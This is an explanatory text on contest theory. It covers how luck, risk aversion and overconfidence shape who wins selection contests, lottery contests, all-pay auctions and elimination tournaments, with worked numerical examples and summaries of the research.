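With long-tailed luck, if a tenth of the firms exit each round, the share of survivors that are skilled peaks after about nine rounds and falls to 59 percent after about 20. Early rounds remove mostly unskilled firms with ordinary luck. The unskilled firms that remain have had extraordinary luck, so they clear the rising threshold while skilled firms with only moderately good luck begin to fail. Eventually only firms with extraordinary luck are left, and an extra point of skill makes almost no difference to a firm's chance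 of surviving.

Denrell and colleagues prove that the effect of stricter selection on survivors' average skill depends on the hazard function of the luck distribution, which measures the share of draws above a given level that are only just above it. If the hazard function keeps rising, as it does for a bell curve, stricter selection always raises that average. If it eventually falls, average skill eventually falls too as selection gets stricter. For a few distributions the hazard function becomes constant, and further selection then makes no difference.

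The same pattern appears in a model that resembles a winner-take-all market. All 50 firms survive, but those that perform better than the market average grow by 10 percent in each period and the others shrink by 10 percent, until the best performer has nearly the whole market. That firm is very likely to be skilled if luck follows a bell curve, but hardly more likely to be skilled than the average firm if luck has long tails.

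### When a higher score does mean higher ability

One condition for treating a higher score as better evidence of ability is that weaker contestants' results are not more spread out. Suppose able contestants average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and unskilled ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that both groups are equally common and their scores follow bell curves. Someone who scores 12 then has an 80 percent chance of being able, but the chance falls to 45 percent at a score of 15 and 2 percent at 18. If both groups had the same standard deviation, a higher score would always be stronger evidence of ability. Under Dekel and Scotchmer's tail dominance, only the chances of very high scores matter in a large field, which makes winning weaker evidence of ability whenever the unskilled have the longer tail.

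Equal spreads of skill and luck do not make winning strong evidence of ability if luck is long-tailed and skill varies little. Denrell and colleagues note that someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck, so an extreme time is proof of ability, whereas a trader with no particular skill can have a spectacular year. Their simulations suggest that the share of skill among survivors keeps rising if skill is long-tailed, because some people are then so much better than others that luck cannot make up the difference.

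Average skill falls only if the threshold for survival rises because contestants have to beat one another. If everyone above a fixed standard survives, it does not fall. Luck must also last. When firms in the simulations drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the long tail, because each period was a fresh test, which a contest for a decisive advantage does not offer. With 35 percent of firms exiting in each period, the share of skilled firms eventually fell if nine tenths of a firm's performance carried over to the next period, but levelled off if eight tenths did.

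Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2024), in *Selecting the Best*, analyse an organisation that wants to identify its best member from several rounds of performance, which reflects ability, effort and luck. They find that it should favour early winners in the final selection, even when performance is almost entirely random. An early win is weak evidence of ability, but it can decide a close case. Favouring early winners also makes early luck persist, and the contestants' efforts amplify the effect.

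## Do less risk-averse contestants win contests of effort?

The contestants discussed so far mostly choose how wide a gamble to take. In many contests they choose only how much to spend, as when a political party sets its advertising budget or a firm decides how many engineers to put on a project. The less risk-averse contestant often spends more and wins more often, but this depends on how spending decides the winner, what the losers pay and how many rivals there are.

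### Spending in a lottery contest

Economists call a contest with the simplest success function, own spending divided by total spending, a lottery contest, because each point spent works like a ticket. If a risk-neutral player spends x, her rival spends y and the prize is R, her average gain is

R · x/(x + y) − x

One more point of spending adds R·y/(x + y)² to her average prize and costs one point. She should spend until the two are equal, which gives x = √(R·y) − y. In the earlier example of two parties competing for an office worth 100, A's best answer to B's 10 was therefore about 22, not 30. If both parties calculate this way, neither wants to change its budget only when each spends R/4, which is 25 here. Each then wins half the time and gains 25 on average.

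Cornes and Hartley (2000) show in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* that n identical risk-neutral players together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Ten such players competing for 100 spend 9 each and gain 1 on average.

Players can also differ in ability. If one player's points count double, both players still spend the same amount in equilibrium, and the more able player wins two-thirds of the time.

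### Spending when the highest bid always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays their bid. No fixed pair of bids is stable, because at least one player could gain by slightly outbidding the other or by bidding less. In equilibrium, players therefore choose their bids at random. If both value the prize at 100, each is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 100. A bid of 30 wins 30 percent of the time and gains nothing on average, like every other bid. Each player spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the value of the prize.

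Hillman and Riley used this auction in 1989 to model lobbying, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries analysed it in 1996 for risk-neutral contestants who may value the prize differently. Suppose the first player values the prize at 100 and the second at 60. The second never bids more than 60, so the first can guarantee a gain of almost 40 by bidding just above that. In equilibrium, the first player gains 40 on average and the second gains zero, as Konrad (2007) explains in *Strategy in contests*.

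These gains determine how the players randomise their bids. The player with the higher valuation is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 60. The other stays out 40 percent of the time and otherwise bids the same way, so he wins 30 percent of the time. In a lottery contest he would win 37.5 percent of the time. Under both rules, the player who values the prize more is more likely to win, but she can still lose.

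### Why risk aversion works in both directions

A contestant's outlay is gone whether or not she wins the prize. A risk-averse contestant therefore has a reason to spend less, because she will have more money left if she loses. Economists call this the gambling effect. But spending more makes losing less likely, and she fears losing more than a risk-neutral player does. This gives her a reason to spend more, which economists call the self-protection effect.

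Whether risk aversion raises or lowers a contestant's spending depends partly on her odds. For a prize of 100, the variance of her winnings is 1,600 if her chance of winning is 20 percent, 2,500 if it is 50 percent and 1,600 if it is 80 percent. Extra spending therefore makes an underdog's result more uncertain and a likely winner's result less uncertain. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, find that risk aversion can raise or lower spending to improve one's chance of winning, but always lowers spending to make the prize larger.

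When two equal players compete, each has an even chance of winning, and spending a little more hardly changes the variance. The effect of risk aversion on spending then depends on prudence, a stronger dislike of facing a risk when one has less money. Spending leaves a contestant poorer whether she wins or loses, so a prudent contestant spends less. Treich proves in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games* that risk aversion lowers spending in such a contest if and only if the players are prudent. Most preferences that economists use in practice are prudent.

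The outcome also depends on what the loser pays. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that the more risk-averse player always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where a loser's payoff does not depend on what he spent. This could happen if outside investors or creditors bear the loss. Spending then reduces a player's payoff only when he wins and can easily afford it, so a cautious player minds it less. Without limited liability, they find no single answer.

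An example shows how much the rules matter. Dora and Emil are equally able and compete for a prize of 100 points. Dora is risk-neutral. Emil has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so his attitude to a gamble of a given size does not depend on his wealth. His utility from a sum z is (1 − e^(−αz))/α, where a higher α means he is more risk-averse. With α = 0.02, he values a 50% chance of 100 points about as much as a certain 28.

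| Rule | Dora's average spending | Emil's average spending | Emil's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| Lottery contest with limited liability | 36 | 45 | 56% |
| All-pay auction | 34 | 50 | 66% |

The result for the all-pay auction follows from a model in Ireland's *Risk Aversion and Aggression in Tournaments* (2004). Each player must randomise so that the other is indifferent between all possible bids. Emil is more risk-averse than Dora and needs a better chance of winning to accept the risk of any given bid, so Dora has to bid low. Emil must bid high enough to keep Dora indifferent, which makes him the more aggressive player. His reason for bidding high is fragile, because he would do equally well on average with any other bid and does so only because the equilibrium requires it.

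Ireland also finds that when two players compete in a series of all-pay auctions, their shares of wins can move closer to one half. Whoever wins early becomes richer and so less afraid of a given loss, and the opponent then bids more aggressively.

### When boldness outweighs ability

Emil's disadvantage in the lottery contest could mean that the wrong person wins. Sahm, in *The Contest Winner*, worked out when a less skilled but bolder player becomes the likelier winner, and March and Sahm (2018), in *Contests as selection mechanisms*, developed the theory and tested it. In their model, two CARA players compete in a lottery contest in which ability multiplies effort:

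player 1's chance = θ₁x₁ ÷ (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)

Here x is a player's spending and θ is the player's ability. If the more able player is also less risk-averse, she is always more likely to win. The interesting case is when the less able player is less risk-averse.

Which player is more likely to win depends on the ratio of the abler player's ability (θ) to her rival's and the ratio of her risk aversion (α) to her rival's. If the ability ratio is at least as large as the risk-aversion ratio, the abler player is more likely to win whatever the prize, and a larger prize improves her odds further. If the ability ratio is smaller, the less able but less risk-averse player becomes more likely to win once the prize is large enough.

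To see why, consider what each player would spend against an opponent exactly like himself. March and Sahm's equations imply that this amount is

(e^(αR) − 1) ÷ (2α(e^(αR) + 1))

The player with the larger product of this amount and ability is more likely to win. When the prize is small, the amount is about a quarter of the prize for everybody, so the abler player is more likely to win. As the prize grows, the amount levels off at 1/(2α). Emil would spend 19 points for a prize of 100 but never more than 25, however large the prize. A less risk-averse player with α = 0.005, who would accept 44 points in place of an even chance of 100, would spend up to 100.

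If Emil is twice as able as this bolder rival, the rival's chance of winning changes with the prize as follows.

| Prize | Bolder, less able player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 46% |
| 300 | 71% |
| 500 | 91% |

Raising the prize at first helps Emil, because a contestant with poor odds is slower to raise his spending. Past a prize of about 94, the difference in risk aversion starts to matter more, and at about 212 the two contestants are equally likely to win. March and Sahm conclude that an organiser who wants the abler person to win should sometimes limit the prize.

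Caution can also help the abler player. If Emil were four times as able as Dora, he would win 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if he were risk-neutral, because he has much to protect and spending more makes his result more certain. But a far more cautious player with the same ability, who would accept a sure 9 points in place of an even chance of 100, would win only half the time.

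These results depend heavily on CARA, and it is hard to believe that someone would spend no more on a prize of a million than on a prize of a thousand. Under the usual alternative, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a person's attitude to a gamble depends on its size relative to her wealth. March and Sahm's simulations with CRRA show the same patterns, but risk aversion has a considerably smaller effect. Suppose Dora meets an equally able player who has 600 points and values money by its square root. Dora wins barely more than half the time if the prize is 200, and 53 percent of the time if it is 1,000.

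### Who stays in a large contest

In a large field, a cautious contestant may not take part at all. Suppose the others have already spent a total of Y. Spending one point then gives a new entrant about a 1/Y chance of winning, so Dora spends it if the prize is larger than Y. Emil values a small chance of winning 100 only as much as Dora values the same chance of winning 43, so he stays out once the total reaches 43. Just two risk-neutral rivals spend 50 between them, which is enough to keep him out.

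A larger prize makes Emil's position worse. His figure never rises above 50, whatever the prize, while two risk-neutral rivals would together spend 500 on a prize of 1,000. Greater ability can make up for his caution, but he needs more of it as the prize grows. In a large field of risk-neutral rivals, he would have to be about 2.3 times as able as they are to stay in for a prize of 100, and about 20 times as able for a prize of 1,000. These figures also assume CARA.

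Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, show that the general pattern does not require CARA. If contestants are equally able and there are enough of the least risk-averse type, everyone else drops out. Ireland reaches the same conclusion for all-pay auctions with many contestants of both types, although the more risk-averse player has the advantage when there are only two players. As in Dekel and Scotchmer's model of inherited gambles, large contests favour less risk-averse contestants more reliably than small ones do.

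However, everybody takes part if the first small amounts of spending are extremely effective, as they are when a contestant's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending. Cornes and Hartley also describe a contest between ten identical risk-averse players that has several equilibria. In one, all ten spend about 6 percent of the prize each. In others, any three of them spend about 18 percent each and the other seven spend nothing. An observer might take the three for risk-takers, although they have the same preferences as the seven who stayed out.

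### March and Sahm's experiment

March and Sahm tested their model on 192 students at the Technical University of Munich. Each student first made ten choices between a certain 180 points and a gamble on 400 points, and the chance of winning the gamble rose from 10 to 100 percent over the ten choices. A risk-neutral student would choose the certain 180 points four times, and the average student chose them about five times.

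The students then competed in randomly matched pairs in lottery contests. They started each round with 600 points. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last 10. In half the sessions, one student's spending counted double. Before each round, both students saw their abilities and how often the other had chosen the certain sum.

Ability had a large effect, and risk aversion had a smaller one. Compared with contests between students of equal ability, the bolder student's chance of winning the smaller prize was about 21 percentage points lower when she was less able than her opponent and 24 points higher when she was more able. The bolder student did better the more cautious her opponent was, and caution helped students who were both bolder and more able, as the theory implies.

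Raising the prize fivefold increased the bolder student's chance of winning by 8 to 10 percentage points when the two students had equal ability and had made similar choices in the first part. When she was the less able student, the change was between −4 and +4 points and was never statistically significant, and her average chance of winning was far below one half at both prizes.

This counts against the CARA version of the theory. March and Sahm give the range of α that corresponds to each number of safe choices. The middle of those ranges implies that, for the €10 prize, a student with four safe choices would beat a student with seven who was twice as able about 70 percent of the time. If the abler student instead valued her 600 points and any winnings by their square root, the bolder student would win 33 percent of the time, which is closer to what happened. March and Sahm suggest that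 an even larger prize might favour the bolder student enough to offset the difference in ability. Results from a €10 prize cannot show how people behave when the stakes are large compared with everything they own.

### Most people spend too much

According to March and Sahm, most experiments find that more risk-averse people spend less in contests. They cite Millner and Pratt (1991) and Sheremeta (2011), among others. Results on gender are less consistent, with some studies finding that women spend less than men and others finding that they spend more.

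Risk aversion explains only part of what people do. Surveys of contest experiments by Sheremeta (2013) and by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) find that people spend considerably more than the equilibrium amount and that their spending varies widely. In March and Sahm's experiment, equally able students competing for a prize of 200 points spent an average of 72 in the first five rounds, when risk-neutral players would have spent 50. With experience, the average fell to 58 in the last five rounds. For a prize of 1,000, equally able students spent about 255 points in the later rounds, close to the risk-neutral 250.

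Risk aversion is a poor explanation for this overspending, since prudent risk-averse players should spend less than risk-neutral ones. Some students may have wanted to win for its own sake. Bolder students had better chances of winning if they said that winning was important to them, that they were ambitious or that they often played board games. But they answered these questions after the contests, so winning may have influenced their answers.

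Mistakes are another explanation. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker had people play three contests that are equivalent for risk-neutral players but usually not for others. No distribution of risk attitudes could explain the results if everyone played the equilibrium exactly. A model in which people differ in risk attitude and also make errors, but make worse errors less often, produced patterns very similar to those in the experiment.

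Overspending, whatever its cause, raises the chance of winning a lottery contest. If the prize is 200 and a rival spends 20, the best reply is to spend 43, which wins 68 percent of the time and gains 94 on average. Spending 100 wins 83 percent of the time but gains only 67 on average. The winner is therefore more likely than the loser to have spent too much, even if both have the same attitude to risk.

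## Does overestimating one's chances help one win?

In most of the models below, a little overconfidence can help a contestant win, but a lot often backfires. The winner of a lottery contest is more likely than the loser to have spent too much, but whether overconfident contestants overspend and win more than their share depends on what they are wrong about, how many rivals they face and what those rivals know.

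### Two mistakes with opposite results

Suppose Felix and Dora are equally able and risk-neutral, and they compete for 100 points in a lottery contest. If both judge their chances accurately, each spends 25 points and wins half the time. Now suppose Felix is overconfident and Dora knows it.

Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, model overconfidence as underestimating the cost of effort. If Felix believes that each point he spends costs him only half a point, he spends 44 and Dora cuts her spending to 22, so he wins 67 percent of the time. He still pays the full cost, so he gains 22 on average, less than the 25 he would gain if both judged the cost accurately, while Dora gains 11.

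In *Confidence and Gender Gaps in Competitive Environments*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2023) instead assume that an overconfident player overestimates what his effort achieves, and therefore his chance of winning. Suppose Felix knows what a point costs but believes his points count double. He then spends 23 and Dora spends 25. He believes his chance of winning is 65 percent, but it is 48 percent.

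The two mistakes differ in their effect on spending. A player who underestimates the cost of effort always wants to exert more. A player who overestimates the effect of his effort also thinks he is already ahead, and the further ahead he is, the less another point adds. When both players spend 25, one more point raises an accurate player's chance by one percentage point, which is just worth its cost. Felix believes his chance is already 67 percent and another point would add only 0.89 percentage points, so he spends less. For any given spending by the rival, this bias raises a player's spending if he thinks his chance is below one half and lowers it if he thinks it is above. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that when two overconfident players meet in such a contest, the more overconfident one is less likely to win.

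In an experiment by Mago and Razzolini (2019), participants judged how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others, then competed in pairs in a best-of-five spending contest. The more confident participants spent less. This fits the second model and not the first, but confidence about an IQ test is only a rough measure of confidence about the contest.

### More rivals and more luck

In a large field, even an overconfident contestant thinks he will probably lose, so overestimating how effective his effort is makes him put in more. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, find that greater overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players and lowers effort when it is high.

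*How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models two-person tournaments in which each player's output is ability times effort, plus luck, and the higher output wins. A slightly overconfident player works harder because he overestimates how much his effort adds to his output, while believing he is slightly ahead barely changes how much he thinks extra effort improves his chances. A very overconfident player expects to win easily, so he works less.

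The table shows Felix's chance of winning when all his rivals are accurate and know about his bias. In the last column, the prize is worth 4, an effort of e costs e²/2, and the difference in luck follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution.

| Felix thinks his effort counts | Lottery contest, one rival | Lottery contest, nine rivals | Tournament with luck, one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (accurate) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
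| 1.5 times | 49% | 24% | 56% |
| 2 times | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| 4 times | 43% | 26% | 48% |

If Felix has nine rivals and thinks his points count double, he spends 24, while an accurate player would spend 9. His rivals each cut their spending to about 7.5, and his average gain rises from 1 to about 2. He gains from his mistake because it discourages the others from spending. An accurate player could get this effect only by committing himself to spend too much.

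The last column matches the finding in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted* (Santos-Pinto, 2022) that a little overconfidence helps a worker against an accurate rival and too much hurts him. An underconfident worker is always less likely to win than his rival.

If several contestants are overconfident, the accurate ones may not compete. Suppose five players in a lottery contest for 100 points all believe that their own points count double. Each spends about 22, so together they spend about 111, which is more than the prize. An accurate player therefore stays out, so the winner must be overconfident. The contest selects for overconfidence at entry, and the five players lose about 2 points each on average. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025, December version) includes the general result that overconfidence can deter rational players from entering.

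Overestimating one's chances may help explain why people spend too much in experiments with several contestants, but it cannot explain why March and Sahm's pairs did, because it lowers spending in a two-person lottery contest between equals.

### Two semifinals and a final

In contests with several rounds, overconfidence about a later round can change behaviour in an earlier one. Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Overconfidence and Strategic Behavior in Elimination Contests*, analyse four equally able players who compete in two semifinals and a final. One player is overconfident, and everybody knows it.

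In their contest success function, equal efforts give equal chances. Otherwise, the player who makes less effort has a chance of

½ × (own effort ÷ rival's effort)^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much effort matters. With an α of 1, a player who makes half as much effort as her rival wins a quarter of the time. An overconfident player multiplies his own effort, raised to the power α, by a bias greater than 1 when he works out his chances.

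In one of their examples, α is 0.9, the winner's prize is worth 11.25, the runner-up's is worth 2.25, and Felix has a bias of 1.1. The solution starts with the final because the players need to know what the final is worth before they can decide how much effort to put into reaching it.

In the final, two accurate players would each make an effort of 4.05. Felix makes an effort of only 3.80 because he thinks he is ahead, and his rival, who expects this, makes one of 3.93. Felix believes he has a 53 percent chance of winning, but his actual chance is 48.5 percent. In this model, an overconfident player is always the underdog in the final.

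An accurate player expects to gain 2.70 from a final against another accurate player, after subtracting the cost of effort. Felix expects to gain 3.24, or 20 percent more, because he overrates his chances and plans to make less effort. Expecting more from the final gives him a reason to work harder in the semifinal. Chen and Santos-Pinto call this the encouragement effect.

Felix also overrates his chance of winning the semifinal, so he thinks extra effort would add less to it. This complacency effect gives him a reason to work less. In this model, a one percent increase in the bias lowers the perceived benefit of extra effort by one percent. With a bias of 1.1, the perceived benefit falls by about 9 percent while the value of the final rises by 20 percent, so encouragement outweighs complacency. Felix's effort is 1.23 and his rival's is 1.12, and he wins the semifinal 54 percent of the time.

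| Felix's bias | Wins semifinal | Wins final if he reaches it | Wins contest | Best chance among his rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 48% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| 1.3 | 56% | 46% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 16.9% | 28.6% |

The players in the other semifinal benefit from Felix's bias because whichever of them wins may meet him in the final. So at a bias of 1.3, his chance of winning the tournament is above a quarter but no longer the highest among the four players.

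Chen and Santos-Pinto find that the overconfident player is the most likely overall winner when three conditions hold. Effort must matter enough, with α above about 0.40. The winner's prize must be much larger than the runner-up's, by a factor of more than about 3.7 if α is 0.9 and more than 15 if α is 0.5. Finally, the bias must be small, because the encouragement effect shrinks as the bias grows and the complacency effect does not.

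How small the bias must be depends on the prizes. If the runner-up gets nothing and α is still 0.9, Felix wins 35 percent of the time with a bias of 1.1, and his best-placed rival wins 26 percent. He is still the most likely winner with a bias of 2, but not with a bias of 3. Two accurate finalists spend nearly the whole value of the prize competing for it, so an accurate player values reaching the final at only 5 percent of the prize. Felix values it at 11 percent, so he is much keener to get there. In these examples, the winner-take-all contest favours overconfidence much more than the one with a prize for second place.

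### When rivals don't know about the bias

These models assume that an overconfident player's rivals know how biased he is, and that he knows they think he is biased but disagrees. Chen and Santos-Pinto say that the encouragement effect depends on the final rival knowing about the bias, because the effect works partly by making her ease off.

In the example with a runner-up's prize, Felix still thinks the final is worth 3.12 if nobody notices his bias of 1.1, because he overrates his own odds. But his rivals no longer reduce their effort, and his overall chance of winning falls from 26.0 to 24.4 percent, below an equal share. If the runner-up gets nothing, secrecy reduces his advantage, but he remains the most likely winner, at 29 percent.

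The evidence on whether people notice such biases is mixed. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a survey by Libby and Rennekamp (2012) in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident. They also cite an experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger (2011) in which most participants believed other people were unbiased. Rivals who know each other well, such as managers in the same firm, may fit the assumption better than strangers do.

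Felix's advantage also depends on having rivals who don't share his bias but are otherwise equal to him. If all four players share it, each wins a quarter of the time, so the contest doesn't select for overconfidence. Chen and Santos-Pinto leave differences in ability to future research. When there is a prize for second place, Felix's bias adds only about one percentage point to his chance of winning, so a modest disadvantage in ability could easily cancel it.

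### How an early win changes the bias

In the four-player model, Felix is as overconfident in the final as he was in the semifinal. *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) instead models a player who learns from winning. A newcomer has either high or low ability, and nobody knows which. His three rivals have a known ability of 1. An overconfident newcomer overestimates the probability that his ability is high, but otherwise interprets his results correctly.

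Suppose high ability is 2 and low ability is 0.5, and that the newcomer and his first rival make equal efforts in a lottery contest. The newcomer then wins two times in three if his ability is high and one time in three if it is low. The effect of a win on his bias depends on how good he is likely to be:

| True probability of high ability | His belief before | True probability after a win | His belief after a win | Change in bias |
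|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 46% | from 20 to 28 points |
| 70% | 90% | 82% | 95% | from 20 to 12 points |

An early win increases a newcomer's overestimate of his probability of being strong if the true probability is below about 32 percent, and reduces it if the true probability is higher. An accurate observer who is almost sure that the newcomer is weak attributes most of the win to luck, while the newcomer takes it as strong evidence of talent. When he is probably strong, his own estimate has little room to rise, and the accurate estimate moves closer to it.

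Unlike Felix's bias, the newcomer's can also make him work harder in the final. Suppose his ability is either 1.5 or 0.5, and the match against his rival would be closer if it were 1.5. Contestants work harder in close matches. The newcomer thinks 1.5 is more likely than his rival thinks it is, so he expects a closer match and works harder. If his high ability were 3 instead, the match would be more lopsided when his ability was high, and he would work less hard than his rival.

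When the two possible abilities multiply to 1, as 2 and 0.5 do, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that more overconfidence always raises the newcomer's chance of winning the whole contest. Their simulations show the same pattern for some other abilities. If the newcomer's true probability of high ability is 25 percent, he wins the contest 18 percent of the time when his belief is accurate, 20 percent when he thinks the probability is 50 percent, and 23 percent when he is certain that his ability is high. Overconfidence makes up for some of his likely lack of ability by making him work harder in the semifinal, but in this example it never raises his chance of winning to an equal share of 25 percent.

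### Underestimating risk

Overconfident people may also win because they take more risk than they realise. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, model risk-averse managers who compete to become chief executive by choosing how risky their projects are. The overconfident managers underestimate the risk of their projects. This is overprecision, whereas Felix and the newcomer overestimate their ability or their chances.

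Fear of failure makes managers hold back, but an overconfident manager thinks failure is less likely and so takes a riskier project. Suppose that ten managers' results follow bell curves with the same average, and that one manager's results have twice the standard deviation of the others'. He comes first about 24 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all ten took the same risk, though in a contest of two he would win only half the time. The ten-manager contest therefore favors the manager who has misjudged the risk, although he may dislike risk as much as the others do.

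Managers who overrate their ability may instead take less risk, and Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) explain why in *Less Risk, More Effort*. Suppose two equal players each think they are better than the other, and the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 10 points if they play safe and 20 if they gamble. A player who thinks he has a 10-point lead expects to win 84 percent of the time in a safe contest and 69 percent in a risky one, so he plays safe to protect his lead. If he thinks he has only a 1-point lead, the figures are 54 and 52 percent. Gambling then appeals to him because it lets both players work less, as in Hvide's model. A manager who is overconfident in both ways has reasons to take more risk and to take less.

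Goel and Thakor also model what happens after the winner becomes chief executive. A risk-averse chief executive turns down some risky projects that would benefit shareholders. Moderate overconfidence corrects for this and raises the firm's value, but too much lowers it, and overconfident chief executives also gather too little information. In the model, promotion favours overconfidence, but the board later dismisses chief executives who are excessively overconfident or excessively timid. The board can do this only because the chief executive still answers to it.

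## Does overconfidence pay when rivals must decide whether to fight?

Rivals over a territory or a market can often back off, unlike contestants who can only choose how much to spend. If they do, the prize goes to whoever claims it. Overconfident people may therefore win some prizes without a fight, because they make claims that people who judge their own strength accurately would not.

### A game of claiming or backing off

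In a model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims it, nobody gets it.

If both could see each other's strength perfectly, the stronger would claim and the weaker would back off. But each sees the other's strength with some error, and claims the resource if

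own strength + own bias > rival's strength + error in seeing it

The bias is positive for someone who is overconfident, zero for someone accurate and negative for someone underconfident. Individuals inherit their bias, and those who gain more have more offspring. Rivals respond only to what they see of a person's strength, so overconfidence does not frighten them off. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) describes an extension in which players can also bluff, and may be punished if they lose a fight and the bluff is discovered.

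Suppose Greta has a strength of 50, and her rivals are equally likely to have a strength of 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 or 75. Everyone sees a rival's strength as 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with even odds. They compete for a resource worth 100, and a fight costs each side 40. Greta meets Hugo, whose strength is 45, and each overrates the other, so she sees 55 and he sees 60. If both judge their own strength accurately, each thinks the other is stronger, so both back off and neither gets the resource. If Greta instead believes that her own strength is 60, she claims the resource, Hugo still backs off, and she gains 100 without a fight.

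The table shows what Greta gains on average when all her rivals are accurate about themselves.

| Rival's strength | Greta is accurate | Greta overrates herself by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 35 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 | 40 | 80 |
| 55 | 15 | 15 |
| 65 | 0 | −20 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all six | 42.5 | 45.8 |

Her bias makes a difference against only two of the rivals. Against Hugo, an accurate Greta claims half the time, while an overconfident Greta always claims. Because Hugo claims half the time, each extra claim gains her r − c/2 on average, or 80. Against the rival with a strength of 65, overconfidence leads her to claim half the time instead of never. He always fights and wins, so she loses c each time. The bias therefore benefits her if r − c/2 is greater than c, which means the resource must be worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight.

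In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence can spread if the resource is worth enough relative to what each side loses in a fight. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the same minimum ratio, 3/2, when errors take one of two values. When errors vary continuously, the minimum is 0.7, so overconfidence can spread even if each side loses more by fighting than the resource is worth. If the losses are large enough, underestimating oneself is better, and a population can also settle into a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people.

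Everyone is worse off when the bias spreads. If all of Greta's rivals also overrate themselves by 10, she gains 36.7 on average if she shares their bias and 33.3 if she is accurate. Overconfidence is still her better choice, but both figures are below the 42.5 she would gain if everyone were accurate, because there are more fights. Once selection over generations has given everyone the same bias, the winner of a contest is no more overconfident than the loser.

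### Error management

Greta can make two mistakes. She can claim the resource and lose a fight, which leaves her 40 worse off, or back off when she could have had the resource, which leaves her 100 worse off. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, explain many human biases by differences of this kind. Their error management theory holds that if one mistake was usually more harmful than the other over the course of evolution, natural selection favoured people who were biased towards making the less harmful one.

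The standard illustration is the smoke alarm. Missing a fire can be fatal and a false alarm is only a nuisance, so manufacturers make alarms sensitive enough to go off too often. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues found the same reasoning in studies of animals that overestimate the danger from predators, and in work on states that assume the worst about their enemies. They believe it can explain most psychological biases. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson disagrees in the case of optimism, and argues that the theory is hard to match with the data and that some evidence contradicts it.

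But a person could act boldly without holding a false belief about her own strength, just as a manufacturer can know exactly how rare fires are and still set a smoke alarm to go off at the first trace of smoke.

### Does the winner need a false belief?

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that it is incomplete to explain overconfidence by the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a conflict. They distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes and point out that a biased belief can accompany optimal behaviour. Castellano (2014), in *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making*, says the disagreement is about where the decision rule comes from. Johnson and Fowler assume that individuals claim a resource if they believe they are stronger, then ask which bias makes that rule work best. Marshall and colleagues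 want to derive the rule from what would be optimal.

Suppose Greta knows that her strength is 50, how large the errors are and how her rivals behave. She sees a rival with an apparent strength of 55, who is equally likely to be a 45 or a 65. If he is a 45, she gains 80 on average by making a claim. If he is a 65, she loses 40. A claim is therefore worth 20 on average, so she should make it even though she does not think she is stronger. If the rival looks like a 65, he is equally likely to be a 55 or a 75, and she should back off because a claim would lose her 5 on average. An overconfident Greta makes exactly the same claims. The first claim also becomes worthwhile at the same ratio, 1.5.

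In *Evolution: Selection for Positive Illusions*, a commentary published alongside the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011) had already noted that the brain could implement the winning strategy in two ways. People could follow a simple rule and overestimate themselves, or they could be fully rational, without overconfidence, and fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left the question of which describes humans better to future research. It is difficult to answer because, as Marshall and colleagues note, only the person who has a biased belief experiences it. An observer sees only the claim, which is the same in both cases.

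Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, writing in the same journal issue as Marshall and colleagues, accept that the behaviour is equivalent. They report that overconfident individuals in the model act like rational ones with full information who add a particular risk premium to every decision. They think the bias is advantageous because it produces equally good decisions with much less information. The calculating Greta has to know how strong her rivals tend to be, how often they claim and how large everyone's errors are, while the overconfident Greta only has to compare two numbers. A bias may also be faster and less demanding for a brain to use, or easier to evolve from what existed before. They add that people have proved poor at the kind of calculation the alternative requires.

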